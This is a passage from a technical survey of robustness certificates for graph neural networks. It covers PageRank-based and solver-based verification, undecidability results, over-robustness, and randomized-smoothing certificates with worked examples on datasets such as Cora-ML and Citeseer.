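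The perturbation set divides the possible edges into fixed edges, which are always present, and fragile edges, which the attacker can include or leave out. For example, if all existing edges are fixed and all absent ones are fragile, the attacker can only add edges. The local budget applies to each node's outgoing edges.

### Exact answers under local budgets

Bojchevski and Günnemann treat the attack as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Here, each node is a state, and an action is a choice of which fragile edges to include at that node. A node with 20 fragile edges has about a million possible actions, but an algorithm called policy iteration finds the best one without listing them.

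For a given graph, let x(u) be the sum of the h values that a walker starting at u expects to collect before the first jump back. It satisfies

x(u) = h(u) + α × (the average of x over the nodes that u links to),

and the margin of u is (1 − α)x(u). Policy iteration solves these equations and then improves the attack at every node. Adding an edge from u helps the attacker if the new destination has a lower x than the current average, and removing an edge helps if its destination has a higher x. If the local budget does not allow all the helpful changes, the algorithm picks those with the largest differences. It then solves the equations for the new graph and repeats both steps until the choice of edges stays the same.

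In a three-node example, t, a and b have h values of 0, 3 and −4, and α = 0.5. The fixed edges are t→a, a→t and b→a. The attacker may add one edge at each node, and the only candidates are t→b, a→b and b→t. In the original graph, x is 2 at t, 4 at a and −2 at b, so the margins are 1, 2 and −1.

- At t, the only current destination is a, with x = 4. Node b has x = −2, so the attacker adds t→b.
- At a, the current destination is t, with x = 2. Node b is again lower, so the attacker adds a→b.
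- At b, the current destination is a, with x = 4. Node t has x = 2, so the attacker adds b→t.

In the new graph, x is −0.4 at t, 2 at a and −3.6 at b. A second round selects the same three edges, so the search ends. The worst-case margin of t is −0.2, so the attacker can change its class. The worst-case margin of a is 1, so its class is safe. Node b already belongs to the rival class and needs a separate run with the signs reversed.

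The best choice of edges does not depend on where the walker starts, so one run covers both t and a. Cora-ML has seven classes, so 42 runs, one for each ordered pair of classes, give the exact worst-case margins of all nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann reported that the algorithm needed only a few iterations and a few seconds, even with 10,000 fragile edges.

### Adding a global budget

With local budgets alone, the attacker can change edges at every node at once. A global budget is more realistic but makes the problem much harder, because the best changes depend on the target. Suppose the attacker in the example can add only one edge in total. The best edge to add against t is t→b, which lowers t's margin from 1 to 0.08. The best edge to add against a is a→b, which lowers a's margin from 2 to 1.33. Node t is therefore robust to one change, but adding both edges lowers its margin to −0.08.

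Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the problem with a global budget is NP-hard. It includes the older problem of choosing k new links to a web page to maximize its PageRank, for which no efficient exact method is known. They therefore compute a lower bound on the margin.

The first step is to add an auxiliary node for each fragile edge. A walker who picks that edge moves to the auxiliary node, then on to the destination if the edge is present. If the edge is absent, the walker returns to the previous node and draws again. Each node's number of outgoing edges therefore stays fixed whatever the attacker does, and the repeated draws give the right probabilities without dividing by a changing degree. The attacker now chooses only whether each fragile edge is on or off, and the problem without a global budget becomes a linear program.

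Counting the changed edges exactly would require products of variables. The relaxation instead counts a changed edge at node i as the walker's visits to i divided by an upper limit on those visits. If the walker visits i half as often as the limit allows, the change uses only half a unit of the budget. The relaxed attacker can therefore make at least as many changes as a real one, so a positive bound still proves robustness. If the bound is negative, Bojchevski and Günnemann try the relaxed solution as an attack on the real graph, as in the attribute certificate.

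### Certified shares and robust training

The experiments used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed with α = 0.85. A fixed set of edges kept each graph connected. A node with d outgoing edges had a local budget of max(d − 11 + s, 0), where s is the attack strength. At s = 10, the attacker can change all but one of a node's edges, or add up to that many new ones where additions are allowed. At s = 6, nodes with five or fewer edges have no budget. Nodes in the processed Cora-ML graph average 3.6 edges, so at low strengths the attacker can change edges only at the minority of nodes that are well connected.

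Many more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. π-PPNP was more robust than label propagation, an older method that spreads the known labels over the graph and ignores attributes. As with altered attributes, nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class were the most robust.

Lowering α also made the predictions more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. With a lower α, the walker stays closer to the target, so the target's own attributes have more influence. This helps against an attacker who changes edges, but it probably makes the predictions more vulnerable to one who can rewrite the target's attributes.

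The certificate can also guide training. For a given worst-case graph, the margin is the sum of the h values weighted by the PageRank values in that graph. These weights are also the derivatives needed for training, so each training step can find the worst graph and then update the network as if that graph were fixed. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried the robust cross-entropy and the hinge loss from the attribute certificate, using labelled nodes only. Training at s = 10 increased the share of nodes certified at that strength by around 13%. On Citeseer, the F₁ score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false and missed assignments, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with the robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge loss.

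### Ordinary GCNs

The PageRank certificate does not apply to ordinary GCNs, which have a ReLU between rounds of averaging. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, developed the first certificate for GCNs under edge changes. They expressed the search for the worst margin as a jointly constrained bilinear program, a well-studied type of problem that contains products of two unknowns, in this case a message-passing weight and a hidden value.

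A small example shows why products loosen a bound. Suppose a weight w lies between 0 and 0.5 and a hidden value z between 0 and 2. The tightest linear limits on their product over this whole range are

max(0, 0.5z + 2w − 1) ≤ wz ≤ min(0.5z, 2w).

At w = 0.25 and z = 1, the product is 0.25, but the limits allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the range of z at 1 gives two smaller problems, and the new limits in each allow only 0.25 at this point.

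Branch and bound repeats this kind of split. It computes a lower bound for each part of the problem, sets aside the parts with a positive bound and splits the others further. The search can stop at any time, since the lowest bound over all parts is still a valid bound for the whole problem. Zügner and Günnemann's branch-and-bound algorithm certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation.

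Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* that this certificate covers only the removal of edges. If the attacker can also add edges, any node in the graph can become a neighbour of the target. With removals alone, only a small neighbourhood of the target matters. For a two-layer GCN, it extends three steps from the target, because removing an edge to a node three steps away changes the degree of a node two steps away.

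### Handing the problem to a solver

Hojny and colleagues studied networks that add up the rows of a node's neighbours, so removing one edge does not change the weights of the others. They encoded the whole network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and gave it to a general-purpose solver.

Let A be 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and let z be a value at its starting node, with limits l and u. The contribution y = Az satisfies

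lA ≤ y ≤ uA and z − u(1 − A) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − A).

If A = 0, the first condition forces y to be 0, and if A = 1, the second forces y to equal z. Similar conditions, with another 0–1 variable, represent each ReLU exactly. The solver first allows fractional values of A, then uses branch and bound to restrict them to 0 or 1. Narrower limits l and u rule out more fractional solutions, and Hojny and colleagues used the graph and the budget to narrow these limits.

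Suppose a node's neighbours contribute 2, 1 and 1 to a hidden unit, and three other nodes would contribute −3, −2 and −1 if linked to it. Without a budget, an attacker could lower the sum from 4 to −6 by removing all three neighbours and adding all three other nodes. With only two changes, the attacker can lower it no further than −1. If the solver has already ruled out the edge that would contribute −3, the lowest sum with two changes is 0. The unit's input then cannot be negative, so its ReLU is linear in that branch of the search.

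For node classification, Hojny and colleagues tested two-layer networks with 32 hidden units on Cora (2,708 nodes) and Citeseer. The attacker could remove up to ten edges, with at most five at any one node. The solver settled every case, taking less than half a second on average. It found 82% of nodes on Cora and 88% on Citeseer to be robust, but these percentages are optimistic because the test considered only one rival class for each node. The narrower limits saved no time on these easy problems.

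The narrower limits based on the graph and budget made more difference in graph classification, where the network assigns one class to a whole graph and the attacker could also add edges. The tests used three-layer networks on 188 small molecules from the MUTAG collection, with an average of 18 nodes, and 600 proteins from the ENZYMES collection, with an average of 33. The global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of the edges. With the smallest local budgets, the narrower limits reduced the average time of the open-source solver SCIP from 606 to 231 seconds on ENZYMES and from 680 to 196 seconds on MUTAG. With larger local budgets, SCIP still left about a third of the ENZYMES cases unsolved after two hours each, even with these limits.

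Even with an exact encoding, a certificate is a proof only if the solver's arithmetic is correct, and solvers work with rounded numbers. The commercial solver Gurobi reported that some of these problems had no solution, although SCIP had found one. A small adjustment removed this error, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated the constraints by more than the permitted tolerance. Hojny and colleagues left out all cases on which the solvers disagreed.

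### Searching without a general solver

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaced the general solver with RobLight, a search designed for graph networks. RobLight treats each fragile edge as present, absent or undecided and runs two quick checks at each step.

The first check leaves all undecided edges as they were in the original graph and runs the network. If the class changes, the search has found an adversarial example and stops. The second check computes lower and upper bounds for every value over all possible settings of the undecided edges, much like interval bound propagation. If these bounds rule out a change of class, the search can skip all those settings. If neither check gives an answer, RobLight fixes one more edge. It first tries the setting that differs from the original graph, which uses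 one unit of the budget, and then the original setting.

In the worst case, the number of checks doubles with every fragile edge. In tests on Cora, it grew far more slowly, with an exponent about 0.29 of its maximum. At that rate, a problem with 30 removable edges needs about 500 checks instead of two billion. RobLight also saves time by recomputing only the values that the latest edge affects and by settling the edges nearest to the target first.

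Lu and colleagues compared RobLight with Hojny and colleagues' program, SCIP-MPNN, and with GNNev, the exact verifier that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska developed earlier in 2025. All the networks had four layers. On Cora, Citeseer and Wisconsin (whose links reveal little about its nodes' classes), the attacker could remove up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and the time limit was 300 seconds per case. On the small graphs, the attacker could add or remove up to 1, 2 or 5 edges, and the limit was 600 seconds. The table shows results for one rival class per case, and the average times include only solved cases.

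| Data | Cases | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.4 s) | 7,509 (27 s) | 8,912 (54 s) |
| Citeseer | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.1 s) | 12,193 (15 s) | 12,935 (13 s) |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 992 (1.2 s) | 768 (18 s) | 844 (39 s) |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.1 s) | not tested | 478 (129 s) |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 (16 s) | not tested | 672 (114 s) |

RobLight was also fast enough to compute exact certified radii, this time against all rival classes. For 580 of the 2,708 nodes on Cora, removing a single edge was enough to change the class. Another 1,447 kept their class under any removals, and 17 exceeded the time limit. So many nodes were fully robust probably largely because nodes in this graph have only two incoming edges on average, which often leaves little to remove.

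Lu and colleagues describe the scalability of exact methods as extremely limited. They knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and 32 hidden units per layer. They also proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

The proof uses a graph to encode the problem of choosing numbers that sum to 0. Suppose a node has incoming edges from four nodes with the values −11, 3, 5 and 8, and the attacker can remove up to three of them. The network uses two ReLUs to compute the absolute value of the sum of the remaining values, and changes the node's class only if the result is 0. The attacker succeeds by removing the edge from the node with value 5, since −11 + 3 + 8 = 0. Finding such a selection among hundreds of large numbers is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete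 problem.

### What no algorithm can verify

Some questions about graph networks cannot be answered by any algorithm, however long it runs. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies networks that add up the neighbours' rows and use ordinary ReLU networks for all other steps. Its first theorem is about networks of this kind that classify whole graphs. No algorithm can decide, for every such network and every description of permitted graphs, whether some permitted graph produces a given integer in a given position of the output. It is also impossible to always decide whether a network assigns every permitted graph to a given class. Both results hold when the descriptions allow graphs of unlimited size, nodes with more than a trivial number of neighbours, and sufficiently expressive node labels.

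The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. Given a list of word pairs, the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose first words join into the same text as their second words. For the pairs (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution because both sides spell aabbaaabb. Sälzer and Lange showed how to construct, for any such list, a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph encodes a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether some graph makes a network output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so the proof needs graphs of unlimited size.

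Their second theorem shows that, for networks that classify nodes, an algorithm can decide whether some permitted input produces a permitted output, provided that each node has a limited number of neighbours and linear inequalities describe the permitted labels and outputs. Under the same conditions, an algorithm can also decide whether a node always receives a given class. A network with k layers uses only information from within k steps of a node, and the limit on neighbours means that there are finitely many ways to arrange the nodes and edges within that distance. For each arrangement, the graph network reduces to an ordinary neural network, which existing methods can verify.

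A certificate with an edge budget covers a finite set of graphs. In principle, one could run the network on every graph in the set, for both node and graph classification, so the impossibility result does not apply. That result does rule out a general procedure for questions such as whether a classifier accepts at least one molecule, of any size, that meets a given description.

### When the true class changes with the graph

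Even an exact certificate has to be interpreted in light of over-robustness, a fault that Gosch and colleagues found. They define it by comparing a network with a reference classifier that represents the true class, considering only nodes on which the two agree in the original graph. An altered graph is an adversarial example if the network's prediction changes while the reference's does not. It is an over-robust example if the reference's prediction changes while the network's does not. Under this definition, a classifier that always returns the same class has no adversarial examples but can have many over-robust ones.

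The artificial graphs have two equally likely classes. The reference for a new node is its most probable class, given its attributes, its links and the known labels of the other nodes. The attacker adds or removes links at the new node.

Suppose links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, and ignore the attributes and the slight evidence from absent links. A node with two neighbours in class A then belongs to A with odds of 16 to 1. If an attacker adds three links to nodes in class B, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of B. A certificate for three added links would guarantee that the network still predicts A, even though B is now more likely. For a node with ten neighbours in A, the same certificate would be desirable, because the odds after the attack would still favour A by 16,384 to 1.

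The right amount of robustness depends on how common attacks are, because a classifier cannot tell from the graph alone whether links were forged. Forged links do not change what an article is about, so if the node really belongs to A, then A is still the right answer after an attack. But if the same graph arose without an attack, B would be the better answer in four cases out of five.

Gosch and colleagues found that combining the networks with label propagation, which uses the known labels at prediction time, significantly reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or ordinary robustness. They also proved that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when classifying a newly added node. The classifier that always chooses the most probable class has the highest possible accuracy, and it has no adversarial or over-robust examples when that class is used as the reference.

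Their result also affects the comparison between π-PPNP and label propagation. π-PPNP kept its predictions under stronger attacks, but the share of certified nodes does not measure how many of those predictions should have changed.

Budgets that depend on a node's degree reduce this problem. Under Bojchevski and Günnemann's local budget with s = 6, a node with five or fewer outgoing edges keeps all of them. In the tests on Cora with up to ten removals, however, the attacker could cut most nodes off from all their neighbours. For those nodes, a certificate at that budget shows that the prediction would stay the same if the model had only the node's own attributes, which is desirable only if those attributes are enough to determine its class.

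## Random edge flipping: a certificate for any graph model

The certificates for altered attributes and edges depend on the formulas inside a network, so each new architecture needs a new proof. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. Bojchevski and colleagues were the first to apply it to graph neural networks. Their certificate covers changes to edges, attributes or both, and works for node classification and graph classification. The guarantee applies to the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the graph, not to a single run of the network.

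### Why one flip probability fails

Flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with 1% probability adds about 79,000 false nonzero entries to some 16,000 real ones, so about five out of six nonzero entries in a noisy copy are false.

This noise also certifies very little. If an attacker changes one entry, the new value appears in 1% of the noisy copies of the original graph but in 99% of the noisy copies of the altered graph. A base classifier that is wrong on just over half of that 1% loses the majority after the attack. The winning class therefore needs about 99.5% of the votes for the certificate to cover one change, and about 99.995% to cover two. A higher flip probability would lower these thresholds but make the real edges even harder to find among the false ones.

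### Separate probabilities for ones and zeros

Bojchevski and colleagues turn each 1 into a 0 with probability p₋ and each 0 into a 1 with probability p₊. Because most entries are 0, p₋ can be large while p₊ stays small. For example, a typical Cora-ML article contains about 51 of the 2,879 recorded words. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, a noisy copy keeps about 20 of these words and adds about 28 false ones. The attacker has two global budgets, r_d for deletions and r_a for additions, and no local budget.

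As with Gaussian noise, the certificate assumes the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote. Suppose an attacker removes one edge and adds another. In each noisy copy of the original graph, the noise flips neither, one or both of these entries. The table shows how often the original and attacked graphs produce each kind of copy when p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01.

| Entries that differ from the original | Copies of the original graph | Copies of the altered graph | Ratio |
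|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.6% | 0.6% | 66 |
| One | 59.8% | 59.8% | 1 |
| Both | 0.6% | 39.6% | 1/66 |

The middle row combines two kinds of copies. Those with neither edge make up 0.6 × 0.99 = 59.4% of the copies of either graph, and those with both edges make up 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.4%. Both kinds have a ratio of 1, so the calculation can treat them as one region.

Suppose that the winning class receives 90% of the votes on the original graph. The least favourable classifier assigns this class to the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor after the attack. These are all the copies in the top row, which account for 39.6 percentage points, and enough from the middle row to make up the other 50.4. On the altered graph, the same copies account for 0.6% + 50.4% = 51% of the votes. The class keeps its majority, so the prediction is certified for this pair of changes. With 85% of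 the votes, the same calculation gives 46%, and the certificate fails.

In general, the copies fall into regions according to the number q of altered entries that the noise has flipped, from 0 to r_a + r_d. Within each region, the ratio of the two probabilities is

[p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) × [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a).

If p₋ + p₊ is less than 1, the ratio falls as q rises, so the greedy calculation can process the regions in order without sorting them first. If p₋ + p₊ equals 1, the ratio is 1 everywhere and any number of changes can be certified, but only because a noisy copy contains no information about the original graph.

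### Why the size of the graph does not matter

The two graphs agree on all other entries, so the noise affects those entries identically and their probabilities cancel out of the ratio. Ten changes give eleven regions, regardless of the graph's size. Lee and colleagues' earlier certificate for discrete data, published in 2019, used up to (d + 1)² regions for an input with d entries, which would be about 62 trillion for Cora-ML's adjacency matrix.

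The result also depends only on the number of changes and the vote, not on which edges the attacker picks. Nodes with the same vote therefore have the same certified radius, which needs to be calculated only once. On ImageNet, with one probability for all flips, the new calculation gave the same certified accuracies as the older one but took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Smoothing still requires running the network on the noisy copies, which takes far longer than either the 2.5-millisecond calculation or the sorting that the method avoids.

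### Deletion noise by hand

The calculation is simple if the noise only deletes edges (p₊ = 0). An example is p₋ = 0.6 with a class that has 99% of the votes.

Suppose first that the attacker removes r edges. A noisy copy of the original graph also lacks all r of them with probability 0.6^r. These copies have exactly the same distribution as the noisy copies of the altered graph. The base classifier is wrong on 1% of the original's copies, and in the worst case all its errors fall within this part. The vote on the altered graph is therefore at least

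1 − 0.01/0.6^r.

For seven removals the bound is 0.64, and for eight it is 0.40, so the certificate covers seven.

If the attacker instead adds r edges, the noise deletes all of them again with probability 0.6^r. The remaining copies contain at least one added edge. No noisy copy of the original graph does, so the vote on the original says nothing about them, and the classifier may be wrong on all of them. The vote is at least

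0.99 × 0.6^r,

which is 0.59 for one addition and 0.36 for two. The certificate covers only one. Even a unanimous vote would not help, since 0.6² is already below one half.

The certificate for removals is often more useful in practice. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that adding edges is easier than removing them in many applications. If an attacker has added up to seven edges before the graph reaches the defender, a certificate for seven removals covers the original graph.

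### Sampling error

Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 noisy graphs to identify the class the model predicts most often and a million to estimate that class's share of the predictions. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

As with Gaussian noise, the number of samples limits the radius. If all one million samples agree, the lower confidence limit for the share is about 0.999995, which certifies 22 removals under deletion noise with p₋ = 0.6. If there are only 1,000 samples and all agree, the limit is about 0.995, which certifies nine removals.

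With more than two classes, it is too pessimistic to assume that all votes against the top class go to a single rival. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore also compute an upper limit for the runner-up's share. To make all the limits hold at once, they divide the permitted error probability among the classes, which makes each limit a little looser. On Cora-ML, this version certified more nodes at small radii and fewer at large ones, with an average gain of 1.2 percentage points.

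### How far the certificates reached

Bojchevski and colleagues tested a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT) and APPNP on Cora-ML and PubMed. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP is an approximate version of the PageRank model. The next table shows the largest certified number of attribute changes for a GCN, averaged over nodes. Randomized ablation, an older method, hides all but a fixed number of randomly chosen entries.

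| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flips, p₋ = p₊ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Randomized ablation, 20% of entries visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With equal flip probabilities, 0.1 was the highest value that kept accuracy reasonably high. Separate probabilities raised the average radius for deletions from 2.03 to 9.99 and also raised the average for additions. In the last row, no node can have a radius above three for additions, because 0.8⁴ is less than one half. Allowing a 1% chance of false words removes this limit.

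Attribute noise reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points across the settings compared on Cora-ML. In some settings it improved accuracy, much like dropout, a common training technique that randomly hides parts of the input. Edge noise was more harmful.

Edges were also harder to certify than attributes, and added edges were the hardest. Most nodes have few neighbours, so a few new edges to another class can outweigh them. The noise also makes added edges harder to certify, because p₊ has to be tiny for edges. In a test with changes to both edges and attributes, the researchers used p₊ = 0.00002 and p₋ = 0.4 for the edges, which adds about 80 false edges to Cora-ML. At these settings, a class needs about 99.998% of the votes for the certificate to cover even one added edge.

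Of the three networks, GAT was the most robust to changed attributes, and APPNP was the most robust to changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of them was really robust, especially to changed edges.

The paper also compares smoothing with the two certificates from 2019. Smoothing did slightly better than the certificate for GCN attributes for deletions and worse for additions. In a test on 50 nodes where the attacker removed edges, it certified many more nodes than the certificate for PageRank models. The comparison is rough because the older methods certify the network itself, while smoothing certifies a vote that may already be more robust than the network. The older methods were also designed for local budgets, which this test did not use.

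### Training on noisy graphs

A network trained only on clean graphs may classify noisy ones poorly, which leaves the vote too divided to certify much. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore apply the same random flips during training. In their tests of attribute changes on Cora-ML, this increased the certified share at every radius.

For images, Salman and colleagues obtained better results in 2019 by training the smoothed classifier directly. Their method averages the predicted probabilities over several noisy copies of an input and computes the training loss from the average. Bojchevski and colleagues tried this on graphs, using 1 to 100 copies. The differences were small, and a single copy, which amounts to ordinary training on noisy graphs, worked best. They suggest this may be because noise in one graph can affect the predictions of all its nodes, whereas noise in one image affects only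 one prediction.

They left adversarial training for later work. Each step of this training attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered graph. This does not certify the network by itself, but it can make the network easier to certify. For graphs, it depends on an attack that can find harmful sets of discrete changes.

### What earlier tests of adversarial training measured

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a basic flaw in earlier evaluations. All the previous studies they list were transductive, so the clean test nodes were already in the training graph. A defence can then store the clean graph and use it in place of any later graph. No attack affects this defence, and it loses no accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that it is an optimal solution to the training problem, but it would be useless on a graph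 that also changes for legitimate reasons.

The trained networks' robustness came partly from the same flaw. Earlier work had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which one network labels the unlabelled nodes and a second learns from those labels. The first network uses the clean graph, so its labels give the second network the clean predictions for the test nodes. Gosch and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and found that most of the robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made a GCN less robust. A more flexible network became almost perfectly robust on Cora by memorising the label that went with each node's attributes.

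They therefore removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. They also replaced the GCN's fixed averaging with a learned one. Their main network, GPRGNN, first computes a table H of class scores from each node's own attributes and then combines the scores over up to ten steps in the graph:

γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H.

Training chooses the coefficients γ, so the network can learn how far to rely on distant nodes when some edges may be false.

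Gosch and colleagues' third change was an attack with a local budget, usually half of a node's edges, as well as a global one. Earlier work limited only the total number of changed edges, often to more than a hundred times the average degree, so an attacker could replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. Like other gradient attacks on graphs, the new attack first works with fractional edges. It then keeps the strongest changes that fit both budgets. To save memory, it considers only a random selection of node pairs at a time.

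Without the local budget, GPRGNN learned to use little of the graph. The coefficients for odd numbers of steps fell almost to zero, and those for zero, two and, to a lesser extent, four steps dominated. An even number of steps can lead back to the starting node, so these terms mostly contain the node's own attributes. With the local budget, the network continued to use each node's neighbours.

On Citeseer, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3% when an attacker with both budgets changed up to 25% of the edges. The accuracy of a GPRGNN trained against this attack fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. Gosch and colleagues then smoothed the networks with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01 and measured certified accuracy.

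| Network and training | No changes | 3 added edges | 5 removed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38% | 2% | 5% |
| GCN, adversarial with both budgets | 35% | 12% | 18% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56% | 44% | 46% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with both budgets | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with global budget only | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The choice of network mattered more than adversarial training. GPRGNN without adversarial training was far better than the GCN with it, probably because a GCN cannot reduce the weight of the false edges that the noise adds. The last row has the best certificates for changed edges, but the kind of training it used makes the network rely less on the graph. A high certified accuracy for edges can therefore mean that a network hardly uses the edges.

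### Intercepting messages from the attacker

The certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues does not use any knowledge of how a GNN works. It also covers each node separately, although a single attack has to work against all of them. Joint certificates take this into account. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that information reaches a node only along edges, and from at most as many steps away as the network has layers.

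The attacker controls up to ρ nodes and can rewrite all their attributes. For each copy of the graph, the noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of each node's attributes with probability p_a. If the noise hides each of the attacker's nodes or cuts it off from the target, the attack has no effect on that copy. Let Δ be the probability that a message from at least one of the attacker's nodes reaches the target. The attacker can lower the winning class's share of the votes by at most Δ and raise a rival's by at most Δ, so the prediction is certified if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

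For example, let p_d = 0.6 and p_a = 0.8. The target's own attributes remain visible with probability 0.2. A direct neighbour's message arrives with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A message from two steps away, along a single path, arrives with probability 0.4² × 0.2 = 0.032. Distant nodes therefore do less harm, but a certificate that only counts flips ignores this difference.

Suppose the winning class has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, so that Δ must be below 0.425. If the attacker controls the target and three of its neighbours, then

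Δ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.92³ = 0.38,

and the prediction is certified. With a fourth neighbour, Δ rises to 0.427 and the certificate just fails. On Cora-ML, rewriting four articles can mean changing more than 11,000 attributes, while the certificates for individual flips covered around ten deletions on average.

Scholten and colleagues computed certificates for Cora-ML in 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for the earlier smoothing method. Their method needs far fewer samples because it compares the winner's lead with 2Δ instead of requiring a vote share extremely close to 1. Δ is hard to compute exactly for larger graphs, so they use an upper bound that treats the paths as independent.

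The method assumes that the defender knows the edges. If an attacker can add unknown ones, messages may arrive by paths that the calculation leaves out. Certification is also impossible once Δ reaches one half, even if the vote is unanimous, which limits the radius. Removing some edges from the graph in advance lowers Δ, and Scholten and colleagues report that this increased certified robustness while accuracy remained high.

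### Different noise for different parts of a graph

Wang, Jia and colleagues developed another smoothing certificate for graph networks in 2020. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) reports that it flips every pair of nodes with the same probability and certifies the total number of flips. Equal flipping is less harmful in small graphs than in Cora-ML. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs, so a 1% flip probability changes one or two of them on average.

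Osselin and colleagues object that some pairs of nodes matter more than others. A molecule's class may depend on a ring of atoms, and a few changes to the ring can alter the class. A single radius for the whole molecule then has to be small, even if the network would tolerate many changes elsewhere. They therefore divide the pairs into regions and give each region its own flip probability. The resulting certificate has a separate number of permitted changes for each region.

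The gain can be large where the network tolerates strong noise. With 99% of the votes and equal flipping within a region, a flipping probability of 0.1 certifies one change there, while a probability of 0.4 certifies 33. A defender could use the lower probability for the ring, so that it stays recognisable, and the higher one for the rest. The defender must know in advance, from chemistry or a measure of importance, which parts determine the class. If the regions are chosen poorly, the certificate is still valid, but strong noise in an important region makes the vote less accurate.

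### Cleaning the noisy graphs

To limit the accuracy lost to strong noise, *AuditVotes* (Lai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cleans each noisy graph before the network classifies it. Its most successful cleaner, SimAug, measures how similar two nodes' attributes are, using weights learned from the training graph's edges. It then removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between similar ones. The flip probabilities determine roughly how many edges it removes and adds. The certificate remains valid because smoothing works for any base classifier, and the cleaner can be treated as part of that classifier.

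To certify against added edges, Lai and colleagues used p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, which gives each Cora-ML node about 560 false neighbours and leaves it two or three real ones. A smoothed GCN without the cleaner had 14.0% accuracy and the same certified accuracy at 5, 10 and 20 added edges, which suggests that it gave all nodes the same class. With SimAug, accuracy was 75.0%. Its certified accuracy at 20 added edges was 71.2% on Cora-ML, 70.9% on Citeseer and 80.0% on PubMed. The test nodes were not in the training graph.

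Lai and colleagues report a 409% improvement in certified accuracy on Cora-ML, but this compares their full method with the GCN that had fallen to 14.0%. The results for removed edges, with p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0, are a better guide to the method's benefit because the ordinary GCN still worked in that setting. At 20 removed edges, SimAug raised certified accuracy from 51.7% to 60.8% on Citeseer, from 48.8% to 61.4% on Cora-ML and from 58.7% to 66.2% on PubMed. The cleaner also improved a deterministic certificate based on votes over parts of a graph.

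The high figures for added edges probably depend mostly on attributes. With this noise, an existing edge appears in 40% of the copies and an absent one in 20%, so each copy reveals little about the real edges. SimAug then selects edges by attribute similarity. On Cora-ML, the cleaned graphs linked nodes of the same class more consistently than the original graph did. This is a reasonable way to classify articles when their links are unreliable, but it offers no protection against an attacker who rewrites attributes, because the certificate assumes that attributes are fixed.

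### Filtering the votes

The second part of *AuditVotes* discards votes when the network's confidence is below a threshold. The network tends to be more accurate when it is confident, so the remaining votes agree more. On Citeseer, this raised an ordinary GCN's reported certified accuracy at 20 removed edges from 51.7% to 61.3%.

The proof behind these figures has a gap. It weights each region by its share of all noisy copies, although the vote now includes only some of them. An attack can also change which votes the filter keeps.

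Suppose deletion noise with p₋ = 0.6 keeps a particular edge in 40% of the copies, and the network confidently predicts class A in all of them. In the other 60%, it confidently predicts B one time in a hundred and is otherwise unsure, so the filter discards the unsure votes. That leaves 40% for A and 0.6% for B, which gives A 98.5% of the remaining votes. With this share, the formula for deletion noise certifies the prediction against the removal of six edges. But if the attacker removes only that one edge, no copy contains it, and all the votes that pass the filter are for B.

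The filtered results may therefore include predictions that an attacker can change. A sound version could treat each discarded vote as a vote for an extra class and apply the ordinary certificate for several classes. The results for SimAug alone do not depend on the filter, and SimAug accounts for almost all of the reported gain for added edges. On Cora-ML, the filter raised certified accuracy for 20 added edges only from 71.2% to 71.3%.

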